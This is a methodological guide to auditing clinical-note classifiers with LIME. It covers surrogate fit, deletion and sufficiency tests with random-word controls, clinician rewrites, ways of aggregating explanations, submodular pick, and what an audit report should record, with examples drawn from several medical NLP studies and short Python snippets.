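A low R² usually means that interactions between words matter, as with "left" and "right". It can also mean that the classifier's output varies at random, or that k is too small, because the software calculates R² after refitting to the selected words.

A low R² is sometimes harmless. If the probability barely changes whichever words LIME removes, with a standard deviation of 0.012, a typical surrogate error of 0.01 gives an R² of only 0.31. The auditor should then conclude that no word in the note matters much. If the standard deviation is 0.30, an error almost ten times as large gives an R² of 0.90. The auditor should therefore report the typical error next to the R².

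A high R² can be an artefact of having many words and few perturbed notes. Suppose a note has 400 distinct words and the classifier's outputs are unrelated to them. At the default kernel width, a surrogate with all 400 words would still reach an R² of about 0.11 with 5,000 perturbed notes, and roughly 0.5 with 1,000. The auditor can avoid this by fitting the surrogate on one set of perturbed notes and calculating R² on another.

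Even a correctly computed R² close to 1 measures fit only on the texts that LIME generated. The surrogate with "chest pain" as a single whole-word feature could therefore fit those texts perfectly and still fail to capture the denial. A quick extra check is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the full note with the classifier's. If they differ by 0.2, the weights poorly explain the classifier's prediction for that note.

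### Deleting the top words, and keeping only them

A more direct test is to remove the listed words and query the classifier again. Researchers usually pair this with the reverse test, in which the classifier receives only the listed words:

comprehensiveness = f(note) − f(note without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(note) − f(top k words alone)

If a list of highlighted words is faithful, removing those words should greatly weaken the prediction (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should leave it nearly unchanged (sufficiency close to zero). "High sufficiency" is easy to misread because papers use it in opposite ways. It is a bad sign in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), but *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* uses it to describe faithful rationales.

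The two tests can disagree, and the combination is informative:

| Without the top words | With only the top words | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability falls | Stays high | The listed words carry the prediction |
| Stays high | Stays high | The words are enough, but the note repeats the evidence elsewhere |
| Falls | Falls | The words matter, but only in context |
| Stays high | Falls | The list misses what the classifier uses |

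Both scores depend on k, so researchers often average them over several values of k and call the result AOPC (area over the perturbation curve). *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* averages over the top 10% to 50% of tokens. In a note with 400 distinct words, even 10% is 40 words, far more than an auditor would report. It makes more sense to average over deletions of one word, two words, and so on, up to the length of the printed list.

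Removing any ten words may lower the probability, so the test needs a control. The code below compares the top words with 99 random sets of the same size. `top_words` contains the listed words with positive weights, and `other_words` contains the remaining distinct words in the note.

```python
import random, re

def drop(words):
    pattern = r"\b(?:" + "|".join(map(re.escape, words)) + r")\b"
    shorter = re.sub(pattern, "", note)
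    before, after = classifier([note, shorter])[:, 1]
    return before - after

rng = random.Random(7)
real = drop(top_words)
control = [drop(rng.sample(other_words, len(top_words)))
           for _ in range(99)]
p_value = (1 + sum(c >= real for c in control)) / 100
```

If deleting the top words lowers the probability more than deleting any of the random sets does, the p-value is 0.01. Words with negative weights need a separate test, in which deleting them should raise the probability, because deleting both kinds together could make their effects cancel.

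The control is fairer if the random words occur about as often as the listed ones. Deleting "pain" may remove a dozen words from a discharge summary, while deleting a rare word removes one. Random words are also easy to beat, because most words in a long note don't affect the prediction. Comparing the top ten words with the next ten in LIME's ranking is a harder test and a better way to decide where to end the list.

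### A deletion test on discharge summaries

Miok and colleagues ran this kind of test on their length-of-stay classifier. They had fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent transformer, on the 467 kidney-stone summaries from their keyword study, cutting each off at 1,024 tokens. For 20 test summaries, they removed LIME's top ten words one at a time and recorded the probability of the class the model originally predicted. They also removed random words for comparison.

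Removing the first one or two words typically caused a sharp fall in the predicted probability, but after three or four, further deletions made little difference. Random deletions lowered the probability more gradually. LIME therefore found words that mattered to this classifier, but most of the words in each top-ten list added little. The probability may also have stopped falling because it was already near its minimum, so the later words might have mattered if Miok and colleagues had deleted them first.

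Miok and colleagues then pooled the 200 words from the 20 lists. Among the most frequent were underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out stopwords and symbols, "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" ranked highest. They regard the unfiltered lists as a weakness of LIME and suggest that such tokens score highly because of their frequency or position. Their experiment can't rule out that the classifier really used the underscores, in which case LIME was right to list them. Deleting only the listed stopwords and symbols, and separately only the listed medical terms, would show which group caused the sharp falls.

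For their last demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension, chronic kidney disease, chest pain and signs of heart damage. LIME made 500 masked versions of the note, and the classifier scored 86 of them (17.2%) above 0.75 for a long stay. One version scored 0.778 even though "dyspnea", "troponin" and the plan to admit her had been removed. They conclude that the classifier makes confident predictions on nonsensical text, which distorts the explanation.

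That conclusion needs the score of the intact note, which the paper does not give. If the intact note scored 0.95, masking usually lowered the score substantially, as it should. If it scored 0.50, the masked versions scored higher, which would be much more worrying. The version that scored 0.778 still mentions diabetes, chronic disease and pain, all of which could reasonably predict a long stay. The classifier was also trained only on kidney-stone summaries, so a cardiac note was unlike its training data even before masking.

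Miok and colleagues say the masked notes also show LIME's instability indirectly, but they did not run LIME repeatedly on the same note, so they did not measure the instability.

### Five words from an MRI report

Rietberg and colleagues applied both tests to their Dutch MRI reports, which they sorted by the reason for the scan: diagnosis, progression or monitoring. They compared LIME with SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP scores a word by its average effect on the output when it is added to different subsets of the other words. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a blank input to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word at each step.

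The table shows the accuracy of three Dutch transformers on the full reports, on each method's top five words alone, and on the reports without those words. Always choosing the most common class gives an accuracy of 0.65.

| | BERTje | RobBERT | MedRoBERTa.nl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Only LIME's words | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Without LIME's words | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
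| Only SHAP's words | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Without SHAP's words | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Only integrated gradients' words | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Without integrated gradients' words | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

When BERTje, the best classifier in Rietberg and colleagues' study, was given only LIME's five words instead of the full report, its accuracy fell by 14 points, more than half of the way down to 0.65. For BERTje, then, the figures don't support their statement that the five words alone give "similar accuracy" to the full report. With SHAP's words, accuracy was nearly as high as with the full report.

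The deletion test gave the opposite result. Removing SHAP's words lowered BERTje's performance by only 3 points, compared with 15 for LIME's and 17 for those of integrated gradients. By this test alone, integrated gradients was the most faithful method, although predicting from just its five words was barely better than guessing the most common class. However, words that the study's radiologist considered valid or perhaps valid made up only 28% of integrated gradients' total score for BERTje, compared with 54% of LIME's and 56% of SHAP's.

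The study had no random-word control, so part of the 15-point loss in accuracy may come from removing any five words. Accuracy can also hide the effect of deleting words. A probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label, and deleting the words behind a wrong prediction can correct it, which raises accuracy. An auditor who repeats these tests should record the probability of the predicted class.

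### Comparing methods by their deletion scores

A comparison on medical literature shows that a single score can leave out a lot. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) did not test LIME, but they explained a BioLinkBERT classifier that judges whether published studies used rigorous methods. They chose 200 study records spread evenly over the range of predicted probabilities, so that uncertain cases were well represented.

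Alongside SHAP and integrated gradients, they tried GPT-4o as an explainer. It could choose which tokens to mask, see how the classifier's output changed, and then assign a score to every token. They tested one version that received the tokens and another that received only their position numbers. To score the explanations, they masked the positive tokens and the negative tokens separately, and averaged the change in probability in the expected direction:

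| Method | AOPC, all tokens (95% CI) | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 (0.200 to 0.244) | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 (0.202 to 0.247) | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 (0.014 to 0.043) | 0.049 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 (0.012 to 0.038) | 0.045 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did poorly even though it tried more masks than SHAP, which needed only 86 for a text of 512 tokens. Tokens that GPT-4o labelled as evidence against rigour tended, if anything, to be evidence for it. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models are far more capable, so this is weak evidence about current models. But an auditor who asks a language model to explain a classifier should run the same deletion test on its answer as on LIME's.

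SHAP and integrated gradients had almost the same overall score, but the correlation between their token scores was only 0.37. Two explanations can pass a deletion test equally well and still give a clinician different accounts of the prediction, because a text usually contains several sets of words whose removal would change the output.

Deletion scores also can't rank classifiers by how well LIME explains them. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the classifier. Suppose one sepsis classifier returns 0.8 only if "fever", "hypotension" and "lactate" are all present, and another returns 0.8 if any of them is. Both return 0.2 otherwise. A perfect list for either classifier contains these three words. When they are deleted one by one, the first classifier's output falls to 0.2 after the first deletion and stays there, so the average drop from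 the original output is 0.6. The second classifier's output falls only after the last deletion, so its average drop is 0.2. *Normalized AOPC* proposes rescaling each score by its possible range, but finding the range takes a lot of computation.

Other faithfulness measures also have faults. Naylor and colleagues used one called infidelity, which adds random noise to the classifier's numerical input and checks how well the explanation predicts the change in output. Lower scores are better. For logistic regression, SHAP scored 0.00184, the true explanation 0.00192 and LIME 0.00195. For another model whose workings can be read directly, the true explanation scored worst. Because infidelity can rank the true explanation below an approximation, it is not a safe basis for choosing between explanation methods.

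### Realistic rewrites by a clinician

Like LIME, a deletion test gives the classifier unnatural text, so a change in probability may come from the missing information or from the broken sentence. Keeping only the top words is worse, because a list of five words looks nothing like a clinical note. A random-word control accounts for the average effect of breaking sentences, but not for how much deleting a particular word breaks one. For example, deleting "no" from "no fever" leaves a normal phrase with the opposite meaning, while deleting "fever" leaves a fragment.

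*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) deals with this by adding softer versions of both tests. Instead of removing a word, they blank out a random part of its vector, and the word's importance score determines how much. This requires access to the classifier's internals, and a partly erased vector isn't natural input either.

A stronger check is to have a clinician rewrite the note so that it remains realistic. The rewrites can also add words, which neither LIME nor a deletion test can do. Here are four versions of the middle sentence in the chest pain note, with the rest unchanged:

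| Middle sentence | Chest pain last week? | Toy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Had chest pain last week. | Yes | 0.7 |
| Had back pain last week. | No | 0.1 |
| Denies chest pain last week. | No | 0.1 |
| Had no chest pain last week. | No | 0.7 |

The last version shows a serious fault in the classifier, which recognises "denies" but not "no". LIME could not have revealed this with any number of perturbed notes, because the original note doesn't contain "no".

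For each note in the check, the clinician can write three versions. The first changes the fact behind a highlighted word, such as whether the doctors intubated the patient. The second keeps the fact but words it differently. The third, a control, makes an edit of similar length to something that shouldn't matter. If the classifier uses the fact, the first version should change the probability much more than the other two. If only the wording matters, the second will change it as well.

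To test a suspected artefact, such as a highly ranked template header, the clinician removes or replaces it and leaves the medical content alone. Any large change in the predicted probability is then hard to justify.

The clinician should finish the rewrites before seeing the classifier's scores, so that the results can't influence the choice of wording. At ten minutes per version, 20 notes take about ten hours, while the queries to the classifier take seconds. Because rewriting takes so long, it is better suited to checking the few words that the audit's conclusions depend on than to replacing LIME.

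Rewrites also test the effect of individual words less precisely. A patient who was never intubated would not have had ventilator settings or sedation for the tube, so a consistent rewrite has to change those passages too. If the probability then falls, the classifier uses information about intubation, but it may not rely on the word "intubated". Replacing only that word with a phrase such as "placed on a ventilator through a breathing tube" would test whether the classifier relies on the word itself.

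## What an audit of clinical notes can conclude

Deletion tests and rewrites show what a classifier does with a single note. A hospital usually wants a conclusion about the classifier as a whole, which requires testing many notes and combining the results carefully. The study of patient safety reports by Chen and colleagues is a useful example because they used individual word lists to draw conclusions about the whole classifier.

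### An audit of safety reports

The hospital's maternity units filed 861 reports in 2019 and 2020 under 25 event types. Chen and colleagues used the 627 reports in the seven most common types. Their best classifier converted each report into numbers with RoBERTa, a general-purpose transformer, and passed them to a support vector machine. It labelled 75% of the 126 test reports correctly, compared with 29% for always choosing the most common type.

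A support vector machine with several classes picks a class by a vote among pairwise comparisons, but LIME needs probabilities. Software usually converts the machine's scores into probabilities, and the most probable class can then differ from the winner of the vote. An audit of such a classifier should state which output LIME explained.

Chen and colleagues show three explanations. The first is for the medication report, where LIME highlighted sensible drug names. The second is for the equipment report that the classifier labelled correctly, where the top words were "our", "handle" and "or". The third is for an equipment report that the classifier labelled as medication, where LIME highlighted "pitocin", "pump", "available" and "use". This list helps to explain the error, because staff usually give Pitocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, through a pump, so a report about a pump may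 well name the drug.

They also list the five most common influential words for each event type:

| Event type | Reports | F1 score | Common influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care coordination | 186 | 0.78 | requested, delayed, patient, not, follow |
| Laboratory test | 122 | 0.96 | specimen, lab, labels, collection, results |
| Medication | 89 | 0.74 | patches, doses, orders, medication, pitocin |
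| Omission or error in assessment | 67 | 0.40 | warning, patient, was, till, late |
| Maternal | 58 | 0.75 | baby, hysterectomy, stable, pumping, hemorrhage |
| Equipment | 56 | 0.67 | instruments, trays, notified, malfunctioning, faulty |
| Supplies | 49 | 0.74 | vendor, sterile, available, needed, OR |

The classifier did worst on the type with the vaguest list. It often mistook assessment errors for coordination problems, and "patient" is on both lists. "OR" in the last row probably means the operating room, so an auditor who converts words to lower case before counting would count it together with the conjunction "or".

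The table does not show how many reports each word came from. There are only 49 supply reports, so a few of them may be enough to put a word in the top five. The lists also cover the whole dataset, so they probably include many reports the classifier trained on.

Two graduate students in human factors then judged whether any highlighted word in each test report was relevant to the predicted event type. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83.

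| Highlighted words | Label correct | Label wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relevant | 78 | 15 | 84% |
| None relevant | 17 | 16 | 52% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the classifier occasionally relies on arbitrary words and that people should check its labels, especially when the highlighted words are irrelevant. The gap in accuracy is too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 51 points. But some of it arises because the students judged relevance against the predicted type, and a report is less likely to contain words relevant to a type it does not belong to. Irrelevant words may also head the list when the classifier's confidence is low and no word changes its output much, because the ranking is then mostly random.

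The main text of the study does not give the perturbation count, the number of highlighted words, the kernel width or the seeds. It also reports no repeated runs, surrogate fit or deletion tests. The kappa of 0.83 measures how well two people agreed about one set of lists, not whether LIME would produce the same lists in another run. Without those checks on LIME, the claim that the classifier relied on "our" and "or" remains unproven. The advice to check the labels is still sound, because a quarter of them were wrong.

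### From single notes to the whole classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word can matter in one note without mattering to the classifier in general, and the reverse. An auditor therefore has to combine many explanations, and different ways of combining them can give opposite rankings. Suppose an audit of 100 notes finds these weights:

| Word | Notes with the word | Weight in those notes | Sum of absolute weights | Mean absolute weight | Mean weight |
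|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 90 | +0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| oxygen | 16 | +0.05 in 8, −0.05 in 8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| sepsis | 7 | +0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| tracheostomy | 2 | +0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

The sum ranks "patient" first because the word is in nearly every note. The mean absolute weight reverses the order and ranks "tracheostomy" first, based on two notes. The ordinary mean does not show that "oxygen" matters, although it does in all 16 notes that contain it.

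In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (2019), van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas examined these choices with LIME on two text classification tasks. They found that Ribeiro and colleagues' original measure, the square root of the summed absolute weights, did not reliably represent the model's overall behaviour. They expected it to favour words such as "the" and "is", whose small weights add up over many texts. Averaging the weights avoids this but assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. They also proposed reducing a word's score if its weights are spread over many classes, which would lower "patient" relative to "specimen" in the safety reports. Both alternatives represented the model better than the original measure.

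Random error makes the bias towards common words worse. At LIME's default settings, with a surrogate error of 0.15, a word that has no effect on the classifier gets an average absolute weight of about 0.005. Absolute values cannot cancel, so if the surrogate includes every word, these weights add up to about 5 across 1,000 notes. That is more than the total of 4 for a word with a real weight of 0.10 in 40 notes.

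Differences in note length also distort the results. Weights tend to be smaller in long notes, so an average over mixed notes mostly reflects the short ones. Length also affects counts of top-ten words, because in a report with only 12 distinct words, ten of them make the list whether they matter or not. It is safer to summarise short and long notes separately and to count only words that pass the audit's cutoff.

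For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten machine learning developers, all of whom used average absolute feature scores. Some knew that this measure can miss a rare feature with a large effect. Okeson and colleagues suggest adding other summaries, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest scores. In a second set of interviews, seven developers compared rankings based on several such summaries and became less certain that they understood the model. That is probably an improvement if the single ranking had made them too confident. The case studies used SHAP on tabular data, but the problem applies to any method that gives each feature a score.

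For each word, an auditor can report the number of notes that contain it, the number of those in which it passes the cutoff, and how often its weight is positive. "Listed in 18 of the 20 notes that contain it" is more informative than "listed 18 times".

### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed showing people a few well-chosen explanations instead of a summary table. Their method, submodular pick, looks for a small set of notes whose explanations together cover the most important words. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in note i, the importance of the word and the coverage of a set of notes V are

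Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

coverage(V) = Σ Iⱼ, over the words j listed for at least one note in V

The method starts with the note whose words have the highest total importance, then repeatedly adds the note whose new words add the most importance. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this shortcut always reaches at least 63% of the total importance that the best set would cover.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers, with six words for each of six documents. The workers were better at choosing the classifier that would do well on new web pages when submodular pick selected the documents than when the documents were selected at random. As van der Linden and colleagues point out, this does not show that the selected documents represent the classifier's general behaviour.

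By default, LIME's `SubmodularPick` explains 1,000 randomly chosen notes and returns five explanations. With 5,000 perturbed notes each, that takes 5 million queries, or about 37 hours at 27 ms per query. LIME's source code also has some traps for a clinical audit:

- The function draws its sample of notes with NumPy's global random generator. Setting `random_state` on the explainer does not fix the sample, so the auditor also has to call `np.random.seed`.
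- It adds signed weights for the same word within a note. With a separate feature for each occurrence, a "pain" at +0.15 and another at −0.15 cancel out.
- With `top_labels=2` and a classifier with two classes, every word's weights cancel, because what raises one probability lowers the other.
- With `feature_selection="none"`, every word in a note counts as covered, so the method tends to pick the longest notes.

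The last of these conflicts with the advice to fit all the words first. The auditor can avoid it by setting every weight below the cutoff to zero and running the selection separately:

```python
import numpy as np

def pick(W, budget):
    size = np.abs(W)
    importance = np.sqrt(size.sum(axis=0))
    covered = np.zeros(W.shape[1], dtype=bool)
    chosen = []
    for _ in range(budget):
        gain = ((size > 0) & ~covered) @ importance
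        gain[chosen] = -1
        best = int(np.argmax(gain))
        chosen.append(best)
        covered |= size[best] > 0
    return chosen
```

`W` has one row per note and one column per word. Because the method avoids repetition, it may show a template header only once even if the header affects hundreds of notes. The method is good for finding suspicious words, but the auditor then has to count how many notes each one affects.

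### Choosing which notes to explain

An audit needs a random sample to estimate how common a problem is, and a targeted sample to find problems that a random sample would miss. If an artefact affects 2% of notes, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. The sample needs 149 notes to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Wrong predictions, especially confident ones, are an obvious target. Borderline notes are also useful because a small change in wording could alter the label. In the safety-report study, the correct type was the classifier's second choice in 12 of the 31 errors. For notes like these, the auditor can set `top_labels=2` in an ordinary LIME run and subtract one class's weights from the other's. If the surrogate includes every word, the differences show which words favour one label over the other.

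Patient subgroups need their own samples. Suppose one clinic's template header has a weight of 0.10 in every note from that clinic, but the clinic writes only 3% of the hospital's notes. Averaged over all notes, the header's weight is 0.003, which is easy to miss. Okeson and colleagues note that an average can hide results for groups such as older patients and patients with certain existing conditions.

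The auditor should report the random and targeted samples separately, because a header that appears in half of the notes chosen for their errors may be rare in the hospital's records as a whole.

### Three claims about one word

A highlighted word can lead readers to three different conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. "Intubated" in a classifier that predicts death in hospital is a good example:

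| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The word affects the output for this note | "Intubated" raises this patient's predicted risk | A reproducible LIME weight and a deletion test on the note |
| The classifier relies on the word generally | "Intubated" raises the predicted risk in most notes that contain it | LIME and deletion tests on a random sample of those notes |
| The word reflects a cause of the outcome | Intubation makes patients more likely to die | Clinical trials or other studies of patients |

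LIME's README uses word weights to predict how deleting words from a single text will change the classifier's output. For a newsgroup post, it subtracts the weights of two header words from the predicted probability to estimate the probability without them. The estimate was close here, but the effect of a deletion can differ greatly from the weight, so the auditor should measure that effect directly.

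To test whether the classifier generally relies on "intubated", the auditor could delete the word from 50 randomly chosen notes that contain it. If the predicted risk falls by more than 0.05 in 41 of them, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that deleting the word has this effect in about 69% to 90% of such notes. The result applies only to this version of the classifier and to notes like those in the sample.

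Neither test can establish causes. Doctors intubate patients who cannot breathe adequately, and these patients often die of the illness that made the tube necessary. A classifier can therefore reasonably use the word "intubated" to predict death, but that is no reason for doctors to stop intubating.

Mistaking an influential word for a cause is harder to spot when the cause is plausible. Chen and colleagues suggest that the common influential words could help explain what contributes to each type of safety event. "Pitocin" is on the list for medication events, but this does not show that the drug is especially prone to errors. Maternity units use it often, and its name helps to distinguish medication reports from other reports. To find out whether it is more prone to errors than other drugs, the hospital would have to compare error rates per dose.

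### Why a sensible list does not clear the classifier

In the safety-report study, the word lists for 15 of the 31 wrong labels included at least one relevant word. Reviewers who accepted every label with a relevant word in its list would have missed nearly half of the errors.

A classifier can also use a medical term as a stand-in for something else. Gendrin, Souliotis and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Patient Populations in Texts Describing Drug Approvals*, trained a transformer on 433 descriptions of cancer-drug approvals, partly to identify the line of therapy, which is whether patients receive the drug as their first treatment or after others have failed. LIME often ranked the relevant word "first" at the top for first-line drugs. But "Korea" was also often important for first-line drugs, and "carcinoma" for second-line drugs, though neither word indicates the order of treatment.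 A reviewer would probably question "Korea", but "carcinoma" looks normal in a text about cancer. Gendrin and colleagues expect such biases to fade as the dataset grows, and an expert corrects the classifier's results before anyone uses them.

Words that stand in for something else can also hide unfair treatment. If a classifier gives patients lower priority when a note mentions an interpreter, LIME may highlight "interpreter", but it cannot show whether the word stands in for language, ethnicity or a particular clinic. The auditor would have to compare the classifier's errors across those groups.

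Information missing from the note is even harder to detect. According to LIME's documentation, the text explainer can highlight only words that are present. Suppose a toy classifier returns 0.8 if a note mentions sepsis and 0.1 otherwise. If a note doesn't mention sepsis, removing words never changes the output, so every weight is zero, even though the missing word is the reason for the low score. Adding a mention of sepsis to the note would show this.

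Some signals, such as note length, do not belong to any one word. If a classifier predicts longer stays for longer notes, removing any word lowers the probability slightly, and all the weights are about equally small. The top ten words will then be more or less random and could easily include several plausible medical terms. A better test is to plot the predicted probability against note length, or to add a neutral paragraph to a few notes.

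### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinical practitioners in the United States to compare four kinds of explanation. Most were nurses, and only three were doctors. The classifier was a transformer that predicted death in hospital from intensive-care admission notes. Participants saw one example of each method:

- LIME, with words coloured by how strongly they supported survival or death
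- highlights based on attention, the transformer's internal weighting of words
- three similar patients who had the predicted outcome
- short written reasons for and against the prediction, from GPT-4.

Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best, and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 participants complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome. Showing similar patients increased trust more than the highlighting methods did, but it was the method participants least wanted to use in practice.

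Supporters of LIME said that it was quick to read and that the shading showed how much each word mattered. Fourteen participants found that the highlighted words matched their own thinking, and one praised the choice of "intubated" and "unresponsive". Others found some of the words irrelevant or wanted fewer repeats. Participants liked the written reasons because they were clear and seemed accurate, and some thought they would help in talking to patients. One participant said that highlights save time but written reasons give more depth.

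These preferences are evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. Hou and Wang also checked beforehand that no example contained obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, so participants did not see the methods' worst explanations.

The written reasons are especially likely to be plausible without being faithful. GPT-4 received the note, the predicted outcome and a prompt to give the three main reasons for and against that outcome, but it did not test how the classifier responded to changes in the note. A newer language model would probably write better reasons, but unless it could query the classifier, it would still be justifying a prediction without information about how the classifier made it. A hospital could reasonably show such reasons to clinicians as a second opinion on the patient, but an auditor needs a method that tests the classifier.

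### What the audit report should record

Because small differences in software or settings can change a word list, the record has to be detailed. In ferret, for example, the default call sets a maximum of 5,000 perturbed texts but no fixed number, so the auditor has to record how many it actually used. This is what a complete record might look like for an invented audit:

| Item | Example entry |
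|---|---|
| Classifier | Length-of-stay model 3.2, with file checksum, tokenizer and preprocessing code; output explained: probability of a long stay |
| Notes | 100 chosen at random; 40 errors, 40 borderline notes and 40 from dialysis patients, reported separately |
| Package | lime 0.2.0.1, with no wrapper |
| Features | `bow=False`, custom splitter attached |
| Mask | The model's own mask token |
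| Perturbation count, n | Four runs of 5,000 per note, averaged |
| Top words, k | At most ten, cut at the last clear gap; `feature_selection="none"`; unfiltered lists attached |
| Kernel width | 25, repeated at 10 and 50; sign changes listed |
| Seeds | 101–104 for the word lists, 201–280 for the stability test |
| Agreement between runs | 20 repeats on each of 45 notes; average top-ten overlap 0.88; no reproducible list for 6 notes |
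| Surrogate fit | Median R² of 0.71 and typical error of 0.09, measured on new perturbed notes |
| Deletion results | Top words lowered the probability by a median of 0.31, random words by 0.03 |

The stability test uses 80 seeds because each of its 20 repeats averages four runs. Auditors should also record who judged the words' clinical relevance and whether those reviewers knew the correct labels.

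Each conclusion should specify the notes it covers, as in "Deleting the template header lowered the predicted probability by more than 0.05 in 34 of the 40 notes that contained it." Another auditor can check that claim and repeat the test when the hospital retrains the classifier.
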